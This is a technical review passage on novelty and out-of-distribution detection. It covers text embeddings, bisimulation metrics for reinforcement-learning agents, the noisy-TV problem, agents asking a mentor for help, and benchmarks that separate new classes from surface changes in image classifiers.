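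Text embeddings may encode negation even when cosine similarity hardly reflects it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examines the text encoders of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to a concept moved its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts (average cosine 0.62 between these movements). A distance that gave more weight to this direction would respond more strongly to negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) proposes a remedy of this kind that re-weights existing embeddings. The re-weighting reduced their correlation with human similarity ratings by about 1%.

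However, a negated sentence is not always novel. "Don't wake me if a storm is coming" is familiar if the chatbot's training data include requests to cancel alerts. These studies compare pairs of sentences, whereas a novelty detector compares a sentence with a whole training set. None of the studies tests whether SNGP, or a similar output layer on a current embedding model, would flag a negation or changed fact that was missing from training.

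### Embedding distance as a novelty signal

Hofmann and colleagues directly tested distance from the training set as a way to detect unfamiliar text, using a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. One detector averaged the token embeddings and measured Mahalanobis distance from the training data. The other, AP-OOD, learned which tokens to emphasise. The table gives each detector's AUROC on four kinds of unfamiliar text.

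| Unfamiliar text | Distance between averages | AP-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.690 | 0.975 |
| Newsroom, another news collection | 0.864 | 0.985 |
| Reddit posts | 0.986 | 0.999 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.998 | 0.998 |

Averaged embeddings easily revealed a change from news to conversation but often missed a change of publisher, even though such a change can make a model fail. Hofmann and colleagues cite work by Ren and colleagues in which a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". AP-OOD's advantage was much smaller for an English-to-French translation model. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, AP-OOD accepted 70% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 77% for the best earlier method.

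For large language models, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a simple detector based on cosine distance works well even without fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning on familiar data can improve detection. *Trust The Typical* (2026), by contrast, cites evidence that pretrained models group texts by domain, and that fine-tuning for a task breaks up these groups and leaves gaps where unfamiliar texts can go unnoticed. Both could be right if fine-tuning increases the differences between classes but reduces those between domains, as happened with the image classifiers trained on a single kind of picture.

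Evidence on whether embedding distance predicts a model's errors is also mixed. Two 2026 papers on classifiers that recognise AI-generated text report opposite patterns. In *Detecting the Machine*, classifiers trained on ChatGPT's output lost the most AUROC on text from two Qwen models, although that text was the closest to ChatGPT's in embedding space. In *Hitting a Moving Target*, a classifier trained on one language model's text worked better on another's when the two models' sentences were harder to tell apart from their embeddings, with a correlation of 0.755.

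The different measures of distance may explain the disagreement. *Detecting the Machine* compares whole distributions of embeddings, while *Hitting a Moving Target* trains a simple classifier to separate two sources and measures distance by its error rate. Such a classifier can exploit one small, consistent difference that hardly affects the distance between the distributions.

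## Distance and novelty in the states an agent meets

An agent is a system, such as a robot or a game-playing program, that repeatedly observes its state, chooses an action and moves to a new state. Mistaking an unfamiliar state for a familiar one can be worse than mislabelling a photograph, because the agent's next action may do damage it cannot undo.

### Units, irrelevant measurements and camera views

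Some agents receive their state as a list of measurements, and the Euclidean distance between two lists depends on the units. Suppose a delivery robot's state consists of its position in metres and its tilt in radians. Rolling forward one metre changes the state by 1, and tilting by half a radian changes it by 0.5, so rolling counts as the larger change. If the designer records tilt in degrees, the same tilt changes the state by about 29. Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation in the training data removes the dependence on units, but it gives extra weight to measurements that hardly varied in training, whether or not they matter.

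Irrelevant measurements also add distance. If the list includes 100 channels of independent random noise, each with a standard deviation of 1, they add an average of 200 to the squared distance between two states, and this amount typically varies by about 28. Rolling forward one metre adds only 1 to the squared distance.

With a camera, the distance between two states depends on the view. A pedestrian 5 metres from a car covers about 100 times as many pixels as one 50 metres away, and so changes the image by about ten times as much in Euclidean distance. Turning the camera slightly can change nearly every pixel even though the road stays the same.

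A robot sees a corridor from above as a greyscale picture of three rows of five tiles, each 10 by 10 pixels. The three central tiles of the middle row are floor, and the other 12 tiles are wall. The robot starts on the left floor tile, and its charger is on the right one. New wallpaper that changes every wall pixel by 0.5 moves the picture a Euclidean distance of √(1,200 × 0.25) ≈ 17.3. A pit that changes every pixel of the middle floor tile by 0.5 moves it only √(100 × 0.25) = 5. The robot can still reach its charger by driving right when only the wallpaper has changed, but driving right takes it into the pit if there is one.

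### A distance based on consequences

A bisimulation metric compares two states by what happens when the agent takes the same actions in both. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, define it for environments in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. An earlier notion, exact bisimulation, treats two states as equivalent only if their rewards and transition probabilities match perfectly, so a tiny error in an estimated probability can separate them. The metric instead gives such states a small distance:

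d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ c_R |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c_T W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) ].

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states. W is the Kantorovich distance, the smallest possible sum of p · d(u, v) over the moves that turn one distribution into the other, where each move shifts probability p from state u to state v. The weights c_R and c_T set how much immediate rewards and later states matter. A natural choice is c_T = γ and c_R = 1 − γ, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ.

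The definition is recursive because W depends on d. To compute d, one starts with every distance at zero and applies the formula repeatedly. Each round multiplies the error by c_T, so with c_T at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is below 0.01 after 44 rounds.

In the corridor, suppose the robot can move forward or wait. It receives a reward of 1 for each step on the charger and 0 elsewhere, and it never leaves the charger or the pit once it is there. With γ at 0.9, the calculation works backwards from the end:

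1. The charger and the pit differ in reward by 1 at every step, so d = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d, which gives d = 1.
2. From the middle tile, moving forward leads to the charger, while a robot in the pit stays there. The distance between these two states is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.
3. From the starting tile, moving forward leads to the middle tile in the safe corridor and to the pit in the other. The distance between the two starting states is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

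New wallpaper changes neither the rewards nor how the robot moves, so the distance between a state with the old wallpaper and the same state with the new wallpaper is 0. If the middle tile is loose and drops the robot into the pit half the time, matching the two distributions means moving half the probability between the pit and the middle tile, which are 0.9 apart. The distance between the distributions is then 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the distance between the starting states is 0.9 × 0.45 ≈ 0.41.

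| Change to the corridor | Pixel distance | Bisimulation distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New wallpaper | 17.3 | 0 |
| Pit on the middle tile | 5 | 0.81 |
| Loose tile that looks like the pit | 5 | 0.41 |

Ferns and colleagues also proved that the metric bounds the difference in value between two states, where a state's value is the total discounted reward that the best behaviour can earn from it. With these weights, the difference is at most d/(1 − γ). The safe starting state has a value of 8.1 and the one before the pit has a value of 0, and this difference equals the bound.

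### Training features to match the metric

The exact calculation requires a list of all states and their transition probabilities, which nobody has for camera images. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train a feature extractor to approximate the metric instead. They take pairs of observations from the agent's experience and minimise

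(‖f(x_i) − f(x_j)‖₁ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W₂(P̂_i, P̂_j))².

The first term is the distance between the two feature vectors. Here r_i and r_j are the rewards the agent received, and P̂_i and P̂_j are a second network's predictions of the next features. W₂ is a variant of the Kantorovich distance that has a simple formula for Gaussian distributions. The loss pushes the feature distance towards the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted futures. The loss uses the actions the agent took, whereas the original metric takes a maximum over all actions.

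Zhang and colleagues tested the method, called DBC, on simulated robots with three kinds of background. On plain backgrounds, a method that learns by reconstructing the image generally did best. With drifting coloured circles or natural videos behind the robot, the other methods got worse and DBC substantially outperformed them. DBC also worked with natural videos after training only on the circles.

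In a driving simulator, DBC travelled 179 metres on average. SAC, a standard algorithm that learned directly from the images, travelled 123 metres, and DeepMDP, which learns features by predicting rewards and the next features, travelled 107 metres. But DeepMDP's crashes were less severe, with an average impact of 1,958 newton-seconds compared with 2,673 for DBC.

Later work casts doubt on how much of the benefit comes from the metric. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared five metric-based methods with SAC and DeepMDP in 370 task configurations. Luo and colleagues proved that the exact bisimulation metric ignores distractions that evolve independently of the agent and never affect reward. In practice, however, SAC and DeepMDP competed strongly with the metric-based methods, and greyscale background videos added little difficulty. When Luo and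 colleagues isolated the metric loss from the other training losses, it helped only marginally to filter out distractions. One method's success on tasks with measured states came largely from predicting the next features and normalising them.

The definition of the bisimulation metric may also need changing. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual version cannot distinguish certain situations because it defines the difference in reward too loosely. They also replace the fixed weights on rewards and next states with weights that adapt during training.

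### A hazard that has never affected the reward

The main objection to measuring novelty with bisimulation is that a trained network can learn only from consequences the agent has experienced. The exact metric separates the corridor with the pit from the safe one because it is computed from what would happen in each. But if no training corridor had a pit, training would not teach the feature extractor to treat a dark floor tile differently from dark wallpaper. The designer would already have to know what a new object does to place it correctly in the representation, just as an image distance that always agrees with human labels requires a perfect classifier.

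Even a hazard that was in view throughout training can go unrecorded. If the robot always waits on its starting tile, it receives no reward in either corridor, so the version of the metric that follows the agent's own behaviour gives the two corridors a distance of 0.

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, prove a more general result for environments without randomness. The average distance between the states an agent visits equals c_R/(1 − c_T) times the average difference in their rewards. If the agent has not yet found any reward, the metric is therefore zero everywhere, and training a representation to match it produces feature collapse. They warn that removing apparently irrelevant information could lead to "unsafe decisions in unseen scenarios". Zhang and colleagues likewise accept that features learned for walking would not help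 a robot pick up objects, because those features ignore the objects.

One response is to give the agent other reasons to keep information. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong add a reward for reaching states that the agent predicts poorly, so that rewards differ even before it succeeds at the task. They also train the features so that the agent's action between two consecutive states can be predicted from them, which preserves information about what the agent can control. On a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill, every method without the extra reward scored near zero. DBC with the extra reward was unstable and also failed, but it succeeded when they also limited the size of the features. These experiments did not test whether agents recognised new hazards.

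*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) removes the task's reward from the metric and compares states by how the agent's actions affect them, so the metric doesn't depend on any particular task. A pit then matters even if falling in doesn't reduce the reward, because the robot can no longer move. The metric might still not capture a chemical spill that slowly corrodes the robot without affecting its steering. The agent must still have met pits in training to learn what they do.

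*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) uses a separate detector that learns which transitions are normal in the training environment. It can then flag both unfamiliar states and familiar-looking states that respond differently to the agent's actions. The paper reports up to a 17% improvement in detection over earlier methods. But the detector can't flag a different response until the agent has acted, so if a normal-looking floor tile gives way, it detects the change only once the agent is falling.

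### The noisy television

Responding to every change leads to the opposite error. Some agents explore by seeking states they predict poorly, on the assumption that they can learn something there. A television showing random noise can hold such an agent's attention indefinitely, because each image is new and none helps predict the next.

Suppose the corridor contains a 10-by-10-pixel screen on which every pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1. The distance between two images on the screen is typically √(100/6) ≈ 4.1, almost as large as the change the pit makes to the whole picture. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which leaves an average squared error of 1/12 per pixel, or 8.3 for the screen, however long the agent watches. The agent soon learns to predict the pit, so the screen becomes more rewarding to look at.

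Researchers have known of the problem since the early 1990s. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber's first solution was to reward a *fall* in prediction error. The error on the television stays at 8.3, so the agent gets no reward for watching it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) uses the same idea, monitoring learning progress to make exploration robust to noise.

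Another solution measures prediction error only in features that the agent can influence. This excludes a television playing on its own, but fails if the agent has a remote control. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment with a television in a maze and an action that changes the channel. *CIG* (2026) uses a similar test in several environments, where the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears.

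A noisy television can distract an agent more than its success rate shows. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compares an agent that receives a novelty bonus with one that only tries to reach a given goal. Adding a noisy television lowered success by about 11% for the agent with the bonus and 8% for the other. But the agent with the bonus spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television. It also visited 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the other agent, and many of the possible states differed only in the noise.

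The exact bisimulation metric assigns distance zero to any two of the television's images if the images affect neither reward nor movement. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) uses a bisimulation metric to direct exploration towards differences that matter to the task. This should make random noise less attractive, but it also makes exploration depend on what the agent has learned about rewards.

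### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar states

When an agent meets an unfamiliar state, it can ask a person or a more capable system what to do. If it judges familiarity by pixel distance, it may ask every time the television shows a new image. If its features omit the pit, it will not ask when it should.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when this can work in theory. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes how risky an action was. The aim is for the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

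The theory assumes that advice carries over to similar states, a condition that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation:

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L ‖s − s′‖.

The mentor's action in state s is m(s), and μ(s, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. If L is 0.1 and two states are 0.2 apart, taking the mentor's action for one state in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02.

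The agent uses a standard learning algorithm to propose an action, then finds the nearest earlier state in which the mentor took that action. If that state is more than ε away, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts, and even a wrong action adds at most L × ε to the risk. The agent also asks occasional extra questions, which keep the learning algorithm accurate and such mistakes rare.

Besides this assumption, the guarantee requires the mentor's behaviour to belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's behaviour can be arbitrarily complicated, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The proof divides the possible states into many small intervals, each with its own correct action, so the agent learns nothing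 about one interval from advice in another.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn high rewards in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the agent still asks for help less and less often.

The similarity assumption is weaker than the bi-Lipschitz condition. In the corridor, the mentor would move forward if the floor were safe and wait if there were a pit. Moving forward at the pit lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 to 0, and the pixel distance between the two pictures is 5, so the assumption holds for this pair if L is at least 0.2. The assumption also allows a distance of zero between corridors that differ only in their wallpaper, since the same advice applies in both. But if the features give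 a distance of zero between the safe corridor and the one with the pit, no value of L is large enough. The agent needs features that separate two states when the advice for one would be dangerous in the other, but those features can ignore other differences.

Ignoring them also means fewer questions. In the 2025 theorem, the number of questions in T steps grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the state's number of dimensions. Leaving aside constants and other factors, a million steps give about 32,000 questions for n = 1, 534,000 for n = 10 and 934,000 for n = 100. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is barely useful when n is large, and suggest that starting with existing data could improve it.

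The theory also does not supply a suitable distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer. They argue that if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent need not construct that encoding or know L, but it must be able to measure the distance to the nearest relevant state. They compare this ability to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which remains an open problem.

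### When trained agents ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested agents in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps towards a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test levels it could be anywhere, but the agent still ran to the right and often jumped over it. A second agent, trained on the altered levels, acted as the mentor.

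Trinh and colleagues tried several rules for when to ask. Five used the agent's uncertainty about which action to take. Others applied Deep SVDD to the game's raw images and to the agent's features. This detector maps familiar inputs close to a central point and measures how far a new input lies from it.

Every rule did better than never asking. But the rules based on action uncertainty mostly triggered questions at the far right wall, after the agent had missed the coin, and rarely when the coin appeared in an unusual place. Deep SVDD barely did better than these rules when it used raw images, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. It did better with the agent's features, but the questions it triggered had no apparent connection to the coin's position. Asking at random times worked about as well as Deep SVDD and significantly better than the rules based on action uncertainty, probably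 because random questions also came early in the level.

Trinh and colleagues trained rules directly on the altered levels to see how much better an agent could do. The table shows how often the agent asked for help under two of these rules.

| Information used to decide | Coin in view | Coin not in view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both rules did far better than the earlier ones, but only the rule that used raw images responded to the coin. The other made the agent ask for help near ledges, where the coin often was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all, since running right was enough to earn the reward in training. The evidence is suggestive but indirect, because detecting the coin would add little to a rule that already succeeds by detecting ledges. Training a simple classifier to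 locate the coin from the features would be a more direct test.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a larger study of 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again surprisingly competitive. Rules based on the agent's action scores did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

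Danesh and colleagues also trained rules for when to ask the mentor, with access to the mentor and the test environments. In 15 of the 19 environments, rules whose inputs included the raw observation did better than rules that used only the agent's features or action probabilities. This suggests that learning to act does not by itself give an agent features from which it can easily tell when to ask. The advantage was smaller in structured environments where the agent's features were already comprehensive.

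## Whether distance between learned features detects new content or surface change

Distance between learned features can mislead a detector in two ways. The features may have collapsed, so that an unfamiliar animal gets the same features as a cat. Or they may respond to changes that don't matter, so that a blurred cat seems more novel than the unfamiliar animal. Giving less weight to those changes would help, but this requires knowing which changes don't matter.

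### Changing what an image shows without changing its class scores

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) tested how much of an image's content a classifier's scores leave out. They built an invertible network similar to i-RevNet, but with a simpler final step. The classifier uses a small subset of the final features, z_s, as its class scores (1,000 for ImageNet) and ignores the rest, z_n.

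Because the network also runs backwards, the researchers could combine z_s from one image with z_n from another and compute the corresponding image. The result looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. Poor accuracy does not explain this, since the network's top-1 error on ImageNet was 29.5%, slightly lower than the 30.4% of a standard 18-layer residual network. They found the same failure in an ordinary 152-layer network by adjusting images until their class scores nearly matched those of other images.

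The paper describes these changes as leaving the "hidden activations" unchanged, but the experiments hold only the class scores fixed. In the invertible network, z_n still differs between the two images, so a detector could detect the change using all the features but not using the class scores alone.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which penalises a low probability for the correct class. The information that an image x contains about its label y divides into two parts:

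I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

Training with cross-entropy increases the first term. Once z_s predicts the labels well, the loss does not push the network to use other evidence about them. For example, if whiskers are enough to identify every cat in the training set, the shape of the ears can stay in z_n. An animal with whiskers but ears unlike a cat's will then get the same scores as a cat.

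Their alternative loss adds a second classifier that predicts the label from z_n, and trains the network to make it fail. This forces all the evidence about the label into z_s. They tested this on two altered versions of MNIST. In one, the position of a single added pixel revealed the digit during training, and the test images lacked the pixel. In the other, each digit had its own background texture during training, and the test images paired digits and textures at random. The table shows the test errors.

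| Network and loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual network, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, alternative loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

All three networks had errors below 1% when the added clue was present. The alternative loss made the invertible network rely more on the digit itself, but the network still made many mistakes. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions about the change, z_s keeps all the information about the label. This can hold only if the image as a whole remains as informative as before.

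These experiments involve known classes, and the alternative loss would help only partly with new ones. It forces z_s to include any feature that distinguishes the training classes from each other. The shape of an animal's ears might be included, because it helps distinguish cats from trucks. But a feature that is the same in every training class does not help predict the label, so the loss does not encourage z_s to include it, even if it would immediately reveal a new class.

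### New classes with familiar features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that distance between learned features can fail to detect a new class. They trained an 18-layer residual network on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), reaching 95% accuracy, and then tested it on photographs of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats' features, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.537. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs.

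Confidence can fail in the same way. A small network trained to tell cars from trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, with confidence as high as for real trucks.

Networks trained on more classes need more varied features, so their features should miss less of what distinguishes unfamiliar images from familiar ones. To measure what was still missing, Li and colleagues took the features of four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and trained a linear classifier on labeled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images. They tested it on other images from the same sets. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from, so they treated this classifier's AUROC as the best any feature-based detector could achieve, and the shortfall from 1 as irreducible error. On the harder sets of unfamiliar images, even this classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly.

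The result is a limit only for linear detectors. In the earlier ring example, no straight line separates the centre from the data, but distance to the nearest training point does. The linear classifier therefore gives a useful estimate of how much information the features hold, but other detectors could in principle do better.

### Directions that add only noise

Even when the features contain the necessary information, irrelevant directions can hide it, as noisy measurements did for the delivery robot. Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by its spread but still counts every direction. Suppose there are 512 independent directions, each with a variance of 1, and a new class differs from the nearest familiar class by 3 standard deviations in just one of them. That difference adds 9 to the squared distance on average. But a familiar input's squared distance averages 512, with a standard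 deviation of about 32, so the new class is hard to notice.

| Directions included in the distance | Approximate AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| All 512 | 0.58 |
| 32, including the relevant one | 0.76 |
| Only the relevant one | 0.97 |

Li and colleagues found a similar effect in trained networks. They ran a principal component analysis on familiar and unfamiliar features together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the features varied most, choosing whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the linear classifier trained on the correct answers.

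However, selecting the directions requires examples of the unfamiliar images, and those selected for one kind of image did not transfer to another. In one of the transformers, the 32 directions that worked best for unfamiliar objects made the detector worse at recognising pictures of textures and photographs of plants and animals. Two other detectors, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only familiar images. On the transformers, they performed only slightly better than plain Mahalanobis distance, or worse.

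Describing the familiar features more accurately can make a model worse at detecting new classes. Mahalanobis distance is based on a model that fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features. Li and colleagues fitted this model to the features of a 50-layer network, then gradually replaced the measured variances with equal variances in every direction. At each step, the model fitted familiar images less well but detected new classes better.

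One possible reason is that dividing by the variance hides unusual values in directions that already vary a lot. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in medical images. The researchers trained networks to classify skin lesions and tested whether 40 detectors flagged images containing pen marks or colour charts, neither of which appeared in the training photographs. Most detectors did better when these objects were similar in colour to the lesions, such as red, than when they were green or black. The average difference in AUROC was 0.071 for feature-based detectors and 0.015 for confidence-based ones. Digitally recolouring the charts had a similar effect, so the result was not due to other differences between the photographs.

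The feature directions most sensitive to the objects' colour tended to be those that already varied widely among familiar images (rank correlation 0.47), and Mahalanobis distance gives such directions little weight. When Anthony and colleagues removed the five most colour-sensitive directions, the difference between colours shrank for several feature-based detectors. They chose the directions using the colour charts and tested their removal on the pen marks, so the selection did transfer in this case, probably because colour mattered in both.

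The missed marks lowered the classifier's accuracy, by 20 percentage points for purple ink and 9 for black. A feature distance can therefore miss surface changes that cause errors, as well as flag some that don't.

### Larger networks and training on outliers

Larger networks trained on more varied data retain more of the relevant information. Li and colleagues compared 12 networks, up to the largest version of DINOv2. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measured the share of images from new classes that it also accepted. With softmax confidence, that share fell from 77% for a 50-layer residual network to 56% for the largest DINOv2. But the linear classifier with access to the correct answers still had an AUROC below 0.95 on DINOv2's features, compared with 1 for perfect detection.

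Pretraining may improve detection partly because the networks have already seen the "new" classes. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the test's unfamiliar images, were much better at detecting those images but hardly more accurate on the familiar classes.

Another approach, outlier exposure, trains the network to give nearly equal class probabilities to a set of unrelated images. In Li and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, this improved detection of most kinds of new content, though not of MNIST digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose surface appearance had changed.

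Adding a class for "other" things has a similar limitation, because the result depends on which examples the designer provides. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

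Classifiers trained on many classes often learn features that help detect unfamiliar inputs, and detectors that use those features can do much better than chance. How well they do also depends on whether the test includes surface changes. Li and colleagues conclude that using a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs is fundamentally misguided, but their experiments show only that it cannot be relied on for every new class, because training may never have required the features that would reveal that class.

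### Testing new content and surface change separately

A fair test needs new classes photographed in the same way as the familiar ones. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, built one for networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They took candidates from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way, and removed four kinds of class:

- Broader or narrower versions of the familiar classes. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes ice cream, which is a familiar class.
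- Classes listed under "organism", where the categories overlap in ways the hierarchy does not record. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, another familiar class.
- Classes that could count as variants of a familiar class if the classifier had learned broader categories than its labels suggest.
- Classes that people cannot reliably tell apart in photographs, such as violas and violins.

The researchers spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and another six removing mislabelled images. The final set has 31,807 images in 637 classes, mostly objects and food. This selection limits surface change but also narrows the test, which provides little evidence about unfamiliar animals.

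Yang and colleagues used it to compare nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. They first measured how well each detector separated the new classes from ordinary photographs of familiar classes. They then replaced the ordinary photographs with corrupted photographs, artistic renditions (such as paintings and toys) or sketches of familiar classes. A detector of new content should still rank the new classes as less familiar than these images. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the detectors.

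| Detector | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
| Largest class score | 0.805 | 0.523 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.648 | 0.436 | 0.378 | 0.307 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |

Nearest-neighbour distance was only slightly better than chance at detecting new classes when the familiar objects were shown in ordinary photographs, and much worse than chance when they were shown in sketches. It ranked a sketch of a familiar object as more unfamiliar than a photograph of a new object about 74% of the time. Softmax confidence also scored below chance (0.5) for renditions and sketches, but by much less.

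The choice of new classes also affects which detector seems best. ViM's AUROC was 0.043 higher than that of softmax confidence on OpenImage-O, another set of unfamiliar photographs, but the two were equal on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues examined the images on which the detectors disagreed most and found that ViM tended to flag pictures that resembled textures, which were more common in OpenImage-O. Part of ViM's apparent advantage in detecting new content therefore probably came from its response to image style.

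### How much of the response comes from the surface

Sketches might differ from ordinary photographs more than new objects do, so Yang and colleagues divided the renditions and the new-class photographs into 100 groups each by distance from the nearest ImageNet image, as measured by a separate network trained without labels on a different image collection. At similar distances, ViM and two other recent detectors (Energy and ReAct) were better at detecting renditions of familiar classes than photographs of new ones. Softmax confidence showed no statistically clear difference.

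This does not fully rule out the alternative explanation, because the separate network's distance is also learned and may understate some differences. But even a small change to a single picture could have a large effect. Yang and colleagues took an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich that three detectors ranked as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images. When they zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, but the detectors ranked the image as less familiar than before.

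| Score | Share of new-class images ranked less familiar than the zoomed ostrich |
| --- | --- |
| Softmax confidence | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

In this photograph, the zoom affected these detectors far more than it affected the classifier, but one photograph is not enough to tell how common such drops are.

Yang and colleagues also tested detectors on five untrained networks with random weights. They argue that such networks have not learned what is familiar, so every AUROC should be close to 0.5. The AUROCs for new classes were close to 0.5, but the detectors tended to rank blurred photographs as more unfamiliar than ordinary ones, and noisy photographs and renditions as less unfamiliar.

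The argument is weaker for detectors such as nearest-neighbour distance, which compare an input with stored training images. Those images define what is familiar even if the network's weights are random. Still, the experiment shows that a network is somewhat sensitive to surface change before any training. A random network mixes pixel values regardless of content, so blur and noise can alter its features considerably, while a photograph of a new object has much the same low-level statistics as any other photograph.

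### Networks designed to preserve distance

These experiments used ordinary classifiers, without the gradient penalty of DUQ or the spectral normalisation of SNGP and DDU. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison of new classes with surface-changed familiar classes for these three methods, so it is unclear whether preserving distance would improve the results or make them worse. The lower bound might keep information about new objects that an ordinary classifier discards. But a sketch is far from a photograph in pixel distance, so the same bound could make the features more sensitive to style.

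Existing tests of these methods leave the question open. In their SNGP papers, Liu and colleagues tested accuracy and calibration on corrupted images, but did not rank those images against images of new classes. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained SNGP on one collection of medical images and tested it on six others. SNGP scored higher than an ordinary network on five of the six, in one case 0.856 compared with 0.497. But collections can differ both in what the images show and in how they were taken, so it is unclear from the scores which difference SNGP detected.

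*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested how well SNGP and DDU detect corrupted ImageNet photographs of familiar classes. DDU had the lowest AUROC of the 18 methods, 0.675. This counts as poor performance in that test because the corruptions lowered the classifier's accuracy by 27%. For someone who wants to detect only new classes, a weak response to corruption would be an advantage if DDU responded more strongly to new classes, which the test did not measure. DUQ had memory and stability problems on ImageNet, so the paper tested it only on CIFAR-10.

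The results for ordinary networks may also hold for spectrally normalised ones. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) compared 18-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without spectral normalisation. For the plain classifier, AUROC on CIFAR-100 images was 0.884 both with and without normalisation, and AUROC on SVHN was 0.941 with it and 0.945 without it. If the constraint has so little effect, the features probably respond to surface change in much the same way with or without it. But neither test measures this, and results on small images are an unreliable guide to results on larger ones. Mucsányi and colleagues found that the ranking of methods differed substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on nine of their 13 tasks.

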